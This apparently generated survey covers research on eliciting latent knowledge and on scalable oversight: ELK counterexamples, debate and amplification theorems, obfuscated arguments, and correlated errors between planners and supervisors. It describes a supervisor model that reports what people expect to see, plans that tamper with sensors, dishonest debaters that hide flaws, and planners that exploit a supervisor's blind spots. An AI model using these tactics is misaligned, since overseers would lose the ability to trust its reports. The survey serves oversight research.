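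The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The imagined people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts as objects that drift, flicker and collide. The world model tracks individual cells. To say whether an object is present, a direct translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so an object with twice as many cells takes about twice as much to describe. The human simulator stores only people's rules about how objects behave, which get longer more slowly as objects get larger. With large enough objects, the human simulator is simpler, so the penalty favours it.

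A penalty on computing time seems more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the world model's work, while the human simulator has to carry out a person's reasoning from scratch for each question. However, checking a huge Game of Life pattern cell by cell can take longer than reasoning about a few coarse counts. Christiano and colleagues were less confident in this counterexample than in the others, since it works only if the training questions are fairly easy for human-style reasoning. They left open whether a carefully chosen set of hard questions could make translation the faster method.

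A third idea is to compare a supervisor's answers across many plans and look for patterns that make no sense. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in the vault's memory. The world model has learned that this corrupts the camera in 49% of cases, but people think the chance is 1%. Such a plan has a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond, by both the model's estimate and people's. The direct translator will report tampering in 49% of cases and protection in 1%, with no special connection between them.

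The diamond appears on camera in about half of the cases. A human would consider tampering and real protection equally unlikely explanations, so the human simulator assigns each a probability of about 25% over all the cases. It almost never reports both together, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. Penalizing such suspicious correlations would count against the human simulator.

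The breaker responds with a supervisor that starts from the human simulator's answers and adjusts them until the correlation disappears. This requires estimating the direction in which people's expectations are wrong. Running the full world model many times would take a lot of compute, but a rough model only twice the size of the human model might be enough. If the world model is a trillion times larger than the human model, cheating this way takes very little compute compared with honest translation. Christiano and colleagues called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give translation a large advantage.

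### Concepts that do not match

Translation can be easy if the world model records what is at every point in space, because the supervisor can search those points for the right diamond and check whether it is in the vault. Translation is harder if the world model uses quantities with no simple relation to diamonds or people. For example, it might forecast a society from general principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worried most about models whose internal concepts fit no human description, whether those concepts are more detailed or more abstract than ours. They noted that people can recognise some computations inside large language models but can't recognise many others. It might be unclear whether such a model's words express its beliefs or predict what a person would say.

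One response is to use amplification or debate to improve people's understanding until they share the model's concepts. Christiano and colleagues thought people might still understand less than the model even if both methods worked as well as anyone could hope. Training a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does may take far more compute than training one to predict how proteins fold. If explanation takes much more compute than prediction, people and their assistants will fall behind a world model that uses a similar amount.

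A human simulator would then imitate the best-informed person that this budget can produce. It would report the clumsy thief and many clever ones, but not an attack that relies on a property of transistors that neither the person nor the assistants understand. Amplification and debate would still help by reducing the number of plans on which the direct translator and the human simulator disagree. The objection also depends on the budget. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system, and people with much more time and computing power might learn what the planner knows.

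The basic problem can arise even without mismatched concepts, though. Friedl and colleagues prove their theorems under the assumption that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

### How far a worst-case argument reaches

The breaker in this game never has to say how likely a bad world is. Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that works in every case because they feared that one that worked for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with too little warning to develop another. They assumed that the world model and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are variables linked by probabilities, but acknowledged that real models would be much messier.

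Arguments of this kind can show that a perfect score on easy questions doesn't guarantee honest answers to hard ones. A developer who expects a direct translator needs another reason, such as evidence that gradient descent tends to find translators first. But these arguments can't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would be enough, since the world model already represents the facts and translating them may be the most natural way to answer.

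The Alignment Research Center's later research plan, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes small test worlds in which ordinary training should succeed. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid with two cameras and a pressure plate, and after 200 steps a robber tries to push the diamond off the edge. The Center saw very little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator in such a world. Researchers can test this because they know where the diamond is and can keep some of the facts out of the labels. They can learn less from these experiments about plans that no person can check, which are the ones that worried Christiano and colleagues.

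### What the planner knows and the world model does not

Even a perfect direct translator may give a wrong answer if it reads only the world model. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that permanently replaces the data from every sensor with what the sensors would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. From then on, the real diamond has no effect on the data, so an economical world model can stop tracking it and use the same internal variable for the diamond in the false data. If the owners ask whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator reads this variable and answers yes, even if a thief has taken the real one.

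The owners could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. But another plan might build a new AI system that is smarter than the world model. The world model can predict that the sensors will go on showing a diamond but not what this system will do, just as a weak chess player can predict a loss to Magnus Carlsen but not Carlsen's moves. The answer about tampering might then be wrong too, and the owners would have to ask whether the plan builds anything that could tamper with the sensors. There may be many more examples like this, each requiring a question nobody has thought of.

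One commenter on the post pointed out that a system can't deliberately exploit a fact it doesn't know. This reassures the owners only if the planner and the world model are the same system. Another commenter argued that a separate planner knows how and why it chose its actions, while the world model is given only the actions. The commenter compared this to plagiarism, the difficulty in Christiano's example of the AI painter. The planner could choose a harmful plan for which the world model forecasts a good outcome, and a truthful supervisor would report that forecast.

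When the supervisor doesn't report what the planner knows, that knowledge is withheld, even though the supervisor isn't simulating anyone and making it more honest wouldn't help. The gap between what the planner knows and what the supervisor reports depends on how much the planner has learned for itself. A search that tries every sequence of actions has learned nothing that the supervisor could leave out, although it may still find plans whose outcomes the world model predicts wrongly. A planner that has learned its own shortcuts may have learned a great deal that the world model hasn't.

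The commenter proposed a single network that does most of its computation in shared layers, with separate small heads for predicting observations, proposing actions and answering questions. Developers could also feed the planner's internal activity directly to the supervisor. The post's author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a design, and described the post as a hardness result for cases without access to the planner. Christiano's December 2022 set-up provides this access by building the supervisor on the planner's own network, but that supervisor could still turn out to be a human simulator.

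### Proposals since 2021

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas, and its *ELK prize results* record 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. The Center gave 32 prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to them.

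One winning proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in a model's answers, because a human simulator's answers can change this way. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put up a false picture faster each time, until he can do it between two frames of video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is missing in the ninth and safe in the tenth. However, a world model might represent the world in something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then be a tiny change in the model but a large change in what it describes, so the honest translator's answers would jump too.

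Other entrants suggested training several supervisors, with different data or random starting points, and keeping those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center answered that this helps only if some of them are already direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will all report the fake diamond as real because they rely on the same misleading evidence, and their agreement would make the false answer look more trustworthy.

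Some proposals relied on a series of increasingly good evaluators. Developers would train the supervisor on each evaluator's judgements and hope that it would extrapolate from the series to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* applies a similar idea to language models. It exposes a model to oversight of varying quality during training, and aims to draw on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center had objected in 2022 that a model given a label for each evaluator's quality could learn what each real evaluator would say. The data would then not determine its answers for an evaluator better than any that existed. Experiments can measure how language models continue such a series.

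The Alignment Research Center turned to a method that doesn't require the supervisor to answer truthfully. Mechanistic anomaly detection would find the normal reason for a model's prediction and check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between frames, the image stays the same because someone designed the fake to match. An alarm could go off whenever the normal explanation fails, even if nobody understands what has replaced it. But this requires an exact definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations in large networks, and the Center thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible.

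*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that the Center has mostly deprioritized this method. Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. The Center now works mainly on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. It hopes to record structure in a network as training creates it, use this record to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, and train the network to lower the estimate. Such a method could detect a danger that never shows up in tests and that a human simulator would miss.

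So far the estimates work best for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns simple layered networks with random weights, and lists trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems. Solving either problem probably requires access to the process that produced the network, because the relevant structure may not be visible in its finished weights. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a researcher who had returned to the Center wrote that it had much clearer answers to most of its critics' questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

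## What has been proved about debate and amplification

A supervisor that has learned to predict what people will believe can keep giving false answers as long as nobody contradicts it. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for contradicting it. The opponent is usually a second copy of the same model. Irving and colleagues chose this because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute, and two copies with the same weights are equally strong. The copies also know the same things, so each can reveal a fact that the other leaves out.

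Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers its network computed while preparing earlier statements. This would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not always easy to refute in front of a judge. They also considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base such a reward, and the two copies could agree on a consistent set of false statements. A strictly competitive reward removes the incentive to collude in this way.

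### What ideal debaters can prove to a weak judge

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which an algorithm takes the place of the human judge. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With the help of one debater, Alice, it can also check evidence that it couldn't have found, such as the solution to an enormous Sudoku. A second debater, Bob, can then look for an objection. Let $H(q,x,y)$ be the judge's verdict on question $q$ after Alice states $x$ and Bob replies $y$. Alice can win exactly when

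$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

or in words, when she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether Black can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every". Alice chooses the values that follow each "there is", Bob chooses those that follow each "for every", and the judge evaluates the formula with those values. Alice can force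 a win if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob challenges it.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob challenges |
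|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. The judge did four additions and tested one number. For the primes below $2^{300}$, 300 splits would be enough. But Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly $2^{150}$ steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

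The theorem avoids this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play optimally and that the judge never makes a mistake. It doesn't establish that training would produce optimal play. Irving and colleagues worry, for example, that two debaters might both become honest and forget how to expose lies, after which one could win by lying again. They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real models to answer every PSPACE question.

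When forecasting a plan's outcome, Alice and Bob can split the simulation as they would a range of numbers, by arguing over its state at the halfway point. But if chance plays a part at each step, Alice can choose random events that each look plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely outcome. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge in an ideal debate needs to read very little. It uses a technique called cross-examination, in which one debater writes down every step of a calculation and the other points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with $s$ simple logical operations, the judge reads about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. This result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing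 power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when debaters have limited computing power. In debates they ran between people, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a huge number used as a challenge in cryptography, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and the honest debater can show this with a fast test that recognises such numbers without finding their factors, together with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$, and it has none above $X$. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor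 RSA-2048, which is far too hard. The dishonest debater can attack the honest proof in the same way, by insisting that it contains an error without saying where.

Splitting the claims further doesn't help. Suppose the dishonest argument grows to 10,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the false one only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, every step the judge checks will be correct, just as it would be in an honest argument.

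Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to reject this trick, since factoring is obviously harder than checking a proof. They worried more about the physics questions in their debates, and described a general recipe that a dishonest debater could follow there. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater uses it to support the answer, then repeats these steps with another subclaim. In the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The judge can't detect the trick from the argument's length, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step.

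Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are conclusions with a polynomial-length proof that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check. Most computer scientists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

An obfuscated argument defeats oversight in a different way from a human simulator, because the honest debater discloses its knowledge that the conclusion is false. But one debater claims that the argument has a flaw, the other denies it, and the judge has no good reason to believe either. Reading each other's activations wouldn't help the debaters, because neither network contains the location of the flaw.

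### Debates that an honest model can afford to win

One way to avoid the problem is to write out the whole argument instead of splitting claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that answers single questions. Suppose that someone could settle a question in $T$ steps, consulting human judgement along the way. In the paper's protocol, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large $T$ becomes. In the paper's example of a legal contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions, people would have to look at only a fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length. The paper also extends the method to human judgements that vary at random.

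The condition is that the model can write an argument so complete that careful people, given enough time, could check every step. For a large computer program, this would mean documentation that answers every possible criticism. A model may correctly judge that a plan is good without being able to write such an argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting claims but changed the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a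 human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

Suppose Alice denies that a number has factors, splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. Bob knows that a factor exists but not where it is, so he gives each range a one-in-ten chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she will probably pick an empty range, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she splits that range into ten again, his error on each part falls to about a hundredth. She therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

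However, Bob could also use small doubts to attack a true argument, so an honest prover needs an argument that can survive them. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers that may contain errors, and $M$ the rule that combines them into a conclusion. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

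An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has $\rho = 10$. Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence do better. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

The main theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer all the subquestions that come up and has a stable argument with $d$ levels, it can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps its average payoff to at most

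$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could. The estimator's costs rise exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small.

The protocol rejects true arguments if the prover can't find a stable version of them, which may be the case for many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, and suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to automatic proof checkers. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. In July 2026 they published a corrected version of the theorem because the original defined stability incorrectly.

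*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same kinds of problem with a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for every question. Alice answers each subclaim, and loses at once if Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on those answers. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support then don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those.

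Over $d$ levels, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, this is at least 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 runs would catch a false answer more than 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, a complete check would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better on such arguments. Their protocol uses less of the opponent's knowledge than the original debate did, because Bob has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

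### Amplification and the agent's copies

In amplification, the human's helpers are also copies of the model being trained, and each round of training teaches the model to do the work of a larger team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process as an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which a model could match exactly only with infinite data, size and training time.

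Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE is also the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve. They therefore expect amplification and debate to have similar power in theory. Barnes and Christiano think that obfuscated arguments may limit both methods.

To judge a planner, the helpers also need access to what it has learned. *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, an online post by Hubinger, quotes a comment in which Christiano explains why he wanted to train an agent and a question-answerer (the planner and supervisor in his later set-up) together. He wanted a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows". If developers trained the agent first and fine-tuned a question-answerer afterwards, he expected the answers to miss statistical regularities that the agent had learned from its main task. The question-answerer would then be less capable than the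 agent and couldn't provide a good reward for it.

Hubinger doubted that it was safe to add reinforcement learning to amplification in this way, and proposed taking the reward from debate. In his scheme, each side of the debate is a person with access to the model. The model learns to imitate what the person and the model produce together, and is also rewarded when its side wins. It is penalised if the person, using tools for inspecting the network, finds signs of catastrophic behaviour. The debate ends as soon as the person and the model accept an argument as sufficient. If every debate ends after the first argument, the scheme is ordinary amplification, and the longer debates last, the closer it comes to pure debate.

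One commenter objected that the usual argument for debate assumes two players who are both trying to win, while Hubinger's players are partly human. Suppose a model advises someone on rock-paper-scissors, and the person plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The model's best strategy is to recommend paper half the time so that the person actually plays each move equally often, which means its advice no longer matches the moves it is trying to produce. Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the scheme to end up as amplification, so a slightly different debate equilibrium didn't worry him much. It remains unclear how much of debate's theoretical support applies to the combination of debate and amplification.

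### Knowledge that does not come in steps

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that a model reaches by reasoning step by step from knowledge that it gets by learning a pattern from data and applying it to new cases. Debate and amplification are designed to check the first kind. A model may have learned the second kind from millions of examples, each of which changed its weights slightly, and it may have no list of reasons to give.

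Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano note that an expert can be justifiably 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An engineer might hear a pump and conclude that its bearings will soon fail, because it resembles hundreds of other pumps. If the building's managers ask about the pump's pressure, temperature and age, each answer may be normal, and none would reveal that resemblance. Hubinger raises a similar worry that amplification would fall short if hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

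Two debaters who both recognised the sound of the pump could agree that it was about to fail. But if one denied it, the other might have no argument a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people would need some other reason to trust what models learn from data.

### When both copies are wrong

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters already know or can predict how the judge will decide. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. In one of their examples, a proposer has two possible answers and two possible arguments, and starts with a random combination. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and an argument that its opponent could refute. If the opponent keeps choosing a reply that doesn't refute the argument, the proposer wins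 every round and never changes its wrong answer.

The opponent in this example counts as optimal by the standard measure, the number of rounds lost in the worst case. If the proposer is always right, every opponent loses every round, so a good opponent and a useless one get the same score. Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting only the losses the opponent could have avoided. Even with this measure, they describe another case in which competing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They also show that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more wrong answers.

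Better scoring can't help if neither debater can discover the error. In July, both copies of the model in the heat pump example predict that the machine will warm the room by five degrees. Neither has a reason to dispute this forecast, because each would expect to lose. In amplification, a manager who asked ten copies would get the same wrong forecast ten times.

Li and colleagues' protocol is a partial exception, because Bob picks subclaims at random and may pick a false one that he also believes. If the human judge knows it is false, Alice loses, and the judge has caught an error that both models share. But the proof equates truth with the human's verdict on the simplest claims. A manager who has read the heat pump's manual could correct the models, while one who has seen only the winter records would probably confirm their mistake.

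## The statistics of choosing and judging with the same data

The two models in the heat pump example make the same mistake, but most pairs of models share some errors and differ in others. The protection a supervisor gives depends on how many errors it shares with the planner and on whether anyone used its judgements to choose the plan.

### Two checkers and one false claim

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. They derive its rate from each model's error rate and the correlation between the models' errors.

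Consider only claims that are false, such as forecasts of a warm room for plans that will leave it cold. Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second model. The models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. Both accept a claim exactly when $E_1E_2 = 1$, and the definition of covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(E_1,E_2) = \Pr(\text{both accept}) - p_1p_2$$

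The error correlation $r$ is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of $E_1$ and $E_2$. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\Pr(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to fall on the same claims. The results below assume that the planner and the supervisor each accept 10% of false claims.

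| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Planner's errors that the supervisor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

However, a loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a lower correlation. Suppose developers replace a supervisor that has $r = 0.4$ with one trained on different data. The correlation falls to 0.25, but the new supervisor lacks some of the planner's facts and accepts 20% of false claims. Now 5% of false claims get past both models, slightly more than before.

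Accuracy sets an upper limit on false agreement, since two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. If the planner accepts 10% of false claims and the supervisor accepts 5%, the share that gets past both is 0.5% when their errors are independent and 5% when the supervisor errs only where the planner does. This tenfold range, which Gorbett and colleagues use as an example, comes entirely from how much the errors overlap.

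Measuring $r$ directly requires knowing which claims are false. Researchers can measure it for language models by giving them questions with known answers, but the correlation may be different for plans that nobody can check.

### The best of a thousand plans

The formula gives the rate of false agreement over a fixed collection of claims. But a planner searches for plans that score well, and some plans score well only because the score is wrong. So the search changes which errors reach the supervisor.

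A small model makes this easier to see. Let $T$ be a plan's true value, which varies between plans with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The planner and the supervisor give the plan these scores:

$$\text{planner: } T + C + A \qquad\qquad \text{supervisor: } T + C + B$$

$C$ is an error that both models make because they learned from the same data. $A$ is the planner's own error and $B$ is the supervisor's. Each error has mean 0 and variance 0.5. All four quantities are independent and normally distributed. For a plan picked at random, both scores are right on average.

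Suppose the planner proposes whichever of 1,000 plans it scores highest. Its scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.414. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 4.58. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true value, so on average half of the winner's score does too, and the plan is worth about 2.29. The shared error and the planner's own error contribute about 1.15 each.

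The supervisor had no part in this choice, so its own error still averages 0 for the winning plan. But it also makes the shared error, so its score averages $2.29 + 1.15 = 3.44$, the plan's true value plus the shared error. This removes half of the overstatement. Managers who wanted a plan worth at least 3 would probably approve this one on the supervisor's advice, although it falls well short. Asking a hundred supervisors with the same shared error would not help, because their average would also be about 3.44.

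Searching more plans increases the overstatement. With only ten plans to choose from, the winner would score 2.18 and be worth 1.09. With 1,000, the planner finds a better plan but overstates its value by more than twice as much.

This example concerns only shared blind spots. The supervisor reports its actual score, and neither model has any information about $C$ to withhold. Comparing their scores can't reveal $C$, because it cancels out of the difference, $A - B$. Developers could compare the two models' scores on millions of plans and learn how large the private errors are without detecting the shared one.

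### Training the planner on the supervisor's scores

In Christiano's set-up of December 2022, a person rewards the planner with the supervisor's help, so the supervisor's scores do influence which plans the planner proposes. If the planner learns to pick the plan that the supervisor rates highest out of 1,000, $B$ no longer averages 0 for the winner, because the search favours plans whose $B$ happens to be high. The winning plan then has a supervisor score of 4.58 and a true value of 2.29, and the supervisor removes none of the overstatement.

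Reinforcement learning can gradually produce the same result, as Dai feared, by rewarding the planner for plans that happen to trigger the supervisor's errors. The errors have to be stable, because a planner couldn't learn to exploit noise that changed each time the supervisor judged the same plan. Errors stored in a network's weights are usually stable enough.

Suppose instead that the planner ranks plans by the average of the two scores. It finds a better plan, worth about 2.45, because averaging cancels some of the private error. But both models score this plan at about 4.29 on average, which is 1.84 too high, so their close agreement is falsely reassuring. The supervisor's score helped choose the plan, so it can no longer serve as a fresh check on it.

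Developers could keep a second supervisor out of training and ask it only about the final plan. This would restore the score of 3.44, but only if they don't keep asking the planner for new plans until that supervisor approves one, because that would again select plans partly for the supervisor's errors. They could also keep training the original supervisor on the plans the planner now proposes. This would remove the errors people recognise in its answers, but not those they share or can't detect.

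### The optimizer's curse

This problem also occurs in decision analysis, without neural networks. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value is on average worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 equal options, it is about 2 too high, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

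The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. When they are three apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. The curse is therefore worst among options that are hard to tell apart, as a capable planner's most promising proposals may be.

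Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment. The analyst treats each estimate as evidence about the option and combines it with an expectation of how good such options usually are, which pulls high estimates down. In the example of the thousand plans, half of the variance in scores is error, so the adjustment halves every score. The winner's score falls from 4.58 to 2.29, which is its true value on average.

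This works only if the analyst knows how large the errors are. Developers who estimated them from disagreements between the planner and the supervisor would find $A$ and $B$ but would mistake $C$ for part of the plans' true value. They would attribute three-quarters of the variance to true value, adjust the winning score to 3.44 and make the same mistake as the supervisor. To measure $C$, they would need either the results of real plans or a judge that doesn't share the error. Such results are unavailable for the plans that worried Alfour most.

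### Splitting the experience in two

The same bias can arise inside a single reinforcement learner. In Q-learning, a common method, the learner keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. The learner uses the same table to pick that next action and to estimate its value. If an action's estimate is too high, the learner tends to pick that action and carry the inflated value into its estimates for earlier situations.

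Van Hasselt (2010) demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning*. The learner could place any of 170 bets, almost all of which lose about five cents per dollar on average, or stop playing for a payoff of \$0. After 100,000 rounds of updates with one common schedule of learning rates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than \$22.

Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. At each step the learner picks one of them at random to update. If it picks $Q^A$, the rule is

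$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The number $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The learner uses table A to choose the action and table B to estimate its value. When it updates table B, the two swap roles. Each experience trains only one of the tables, so B doesn't particularly tend to overestimate the actions that A rates highest. In the roulette test, this method got close to the true values much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

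Van Hasselt stressed that the two tables must learn from separate experience. He also proved that two independent, unbiased sets of estimates can underestimate the best action's value. This happens because A sometimes chooses the wrong action, and B gives, on average, the true value of whichever action A chose. This error would be harmless in a supervisor, whose job is to estimate the value of the proposed plan, whether or not a better one exists.

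Large networks make the separation harder to achieve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) applied the idea to neural networks in a method called Double DQN, which takes the second estimate from an older copy of the same network. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari video games, because the copy's errors remain close to the original's. They trained two estimators and varied how much of the network the estimators shared.

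| Design | Overestimation | Typical game score, compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads on one network | Generally the highest of the three | 31% better |
| Shared early layers, separate later ones | In between, often below zero | 32% better |
| Two separate networks | Generally the lowest, often below zero | 23% better |

In a further test on 11 of the games, Nagarajan and colleagues also divided the experience between the two estimators with no overlap. This further reduced overestimation in both the two-headed network and the separate networks. But it also made the two-headed network play slightly worse and the separate networks much worse, perhaps because each had to generalise from less data.

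Shared layers and shared data helped the estimators learn but also made their errors more alike. A supervisor built as a head on the planner's network faces the same trade-off between informed oversight and independent errors. The comparison is limited because both heads in these experiments predicted game scores and the game kept supplying the true rewards, whereas Christiano's supervisor answers questions that people have to grade.

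Other designers accept the shared data and correct for it. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trained two critics, networks that estimate how good an action is, for controlling simulated robots. Both learned from the same stored experience. Fujimoto and colleagues noted that such critics aren't entirely independent, and that the second sometimes rates an action even higher than the first, whose rating is already too high. Their method therefore trains the critics towards the lower of the two values:

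$$y = R + \gamma\,\min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

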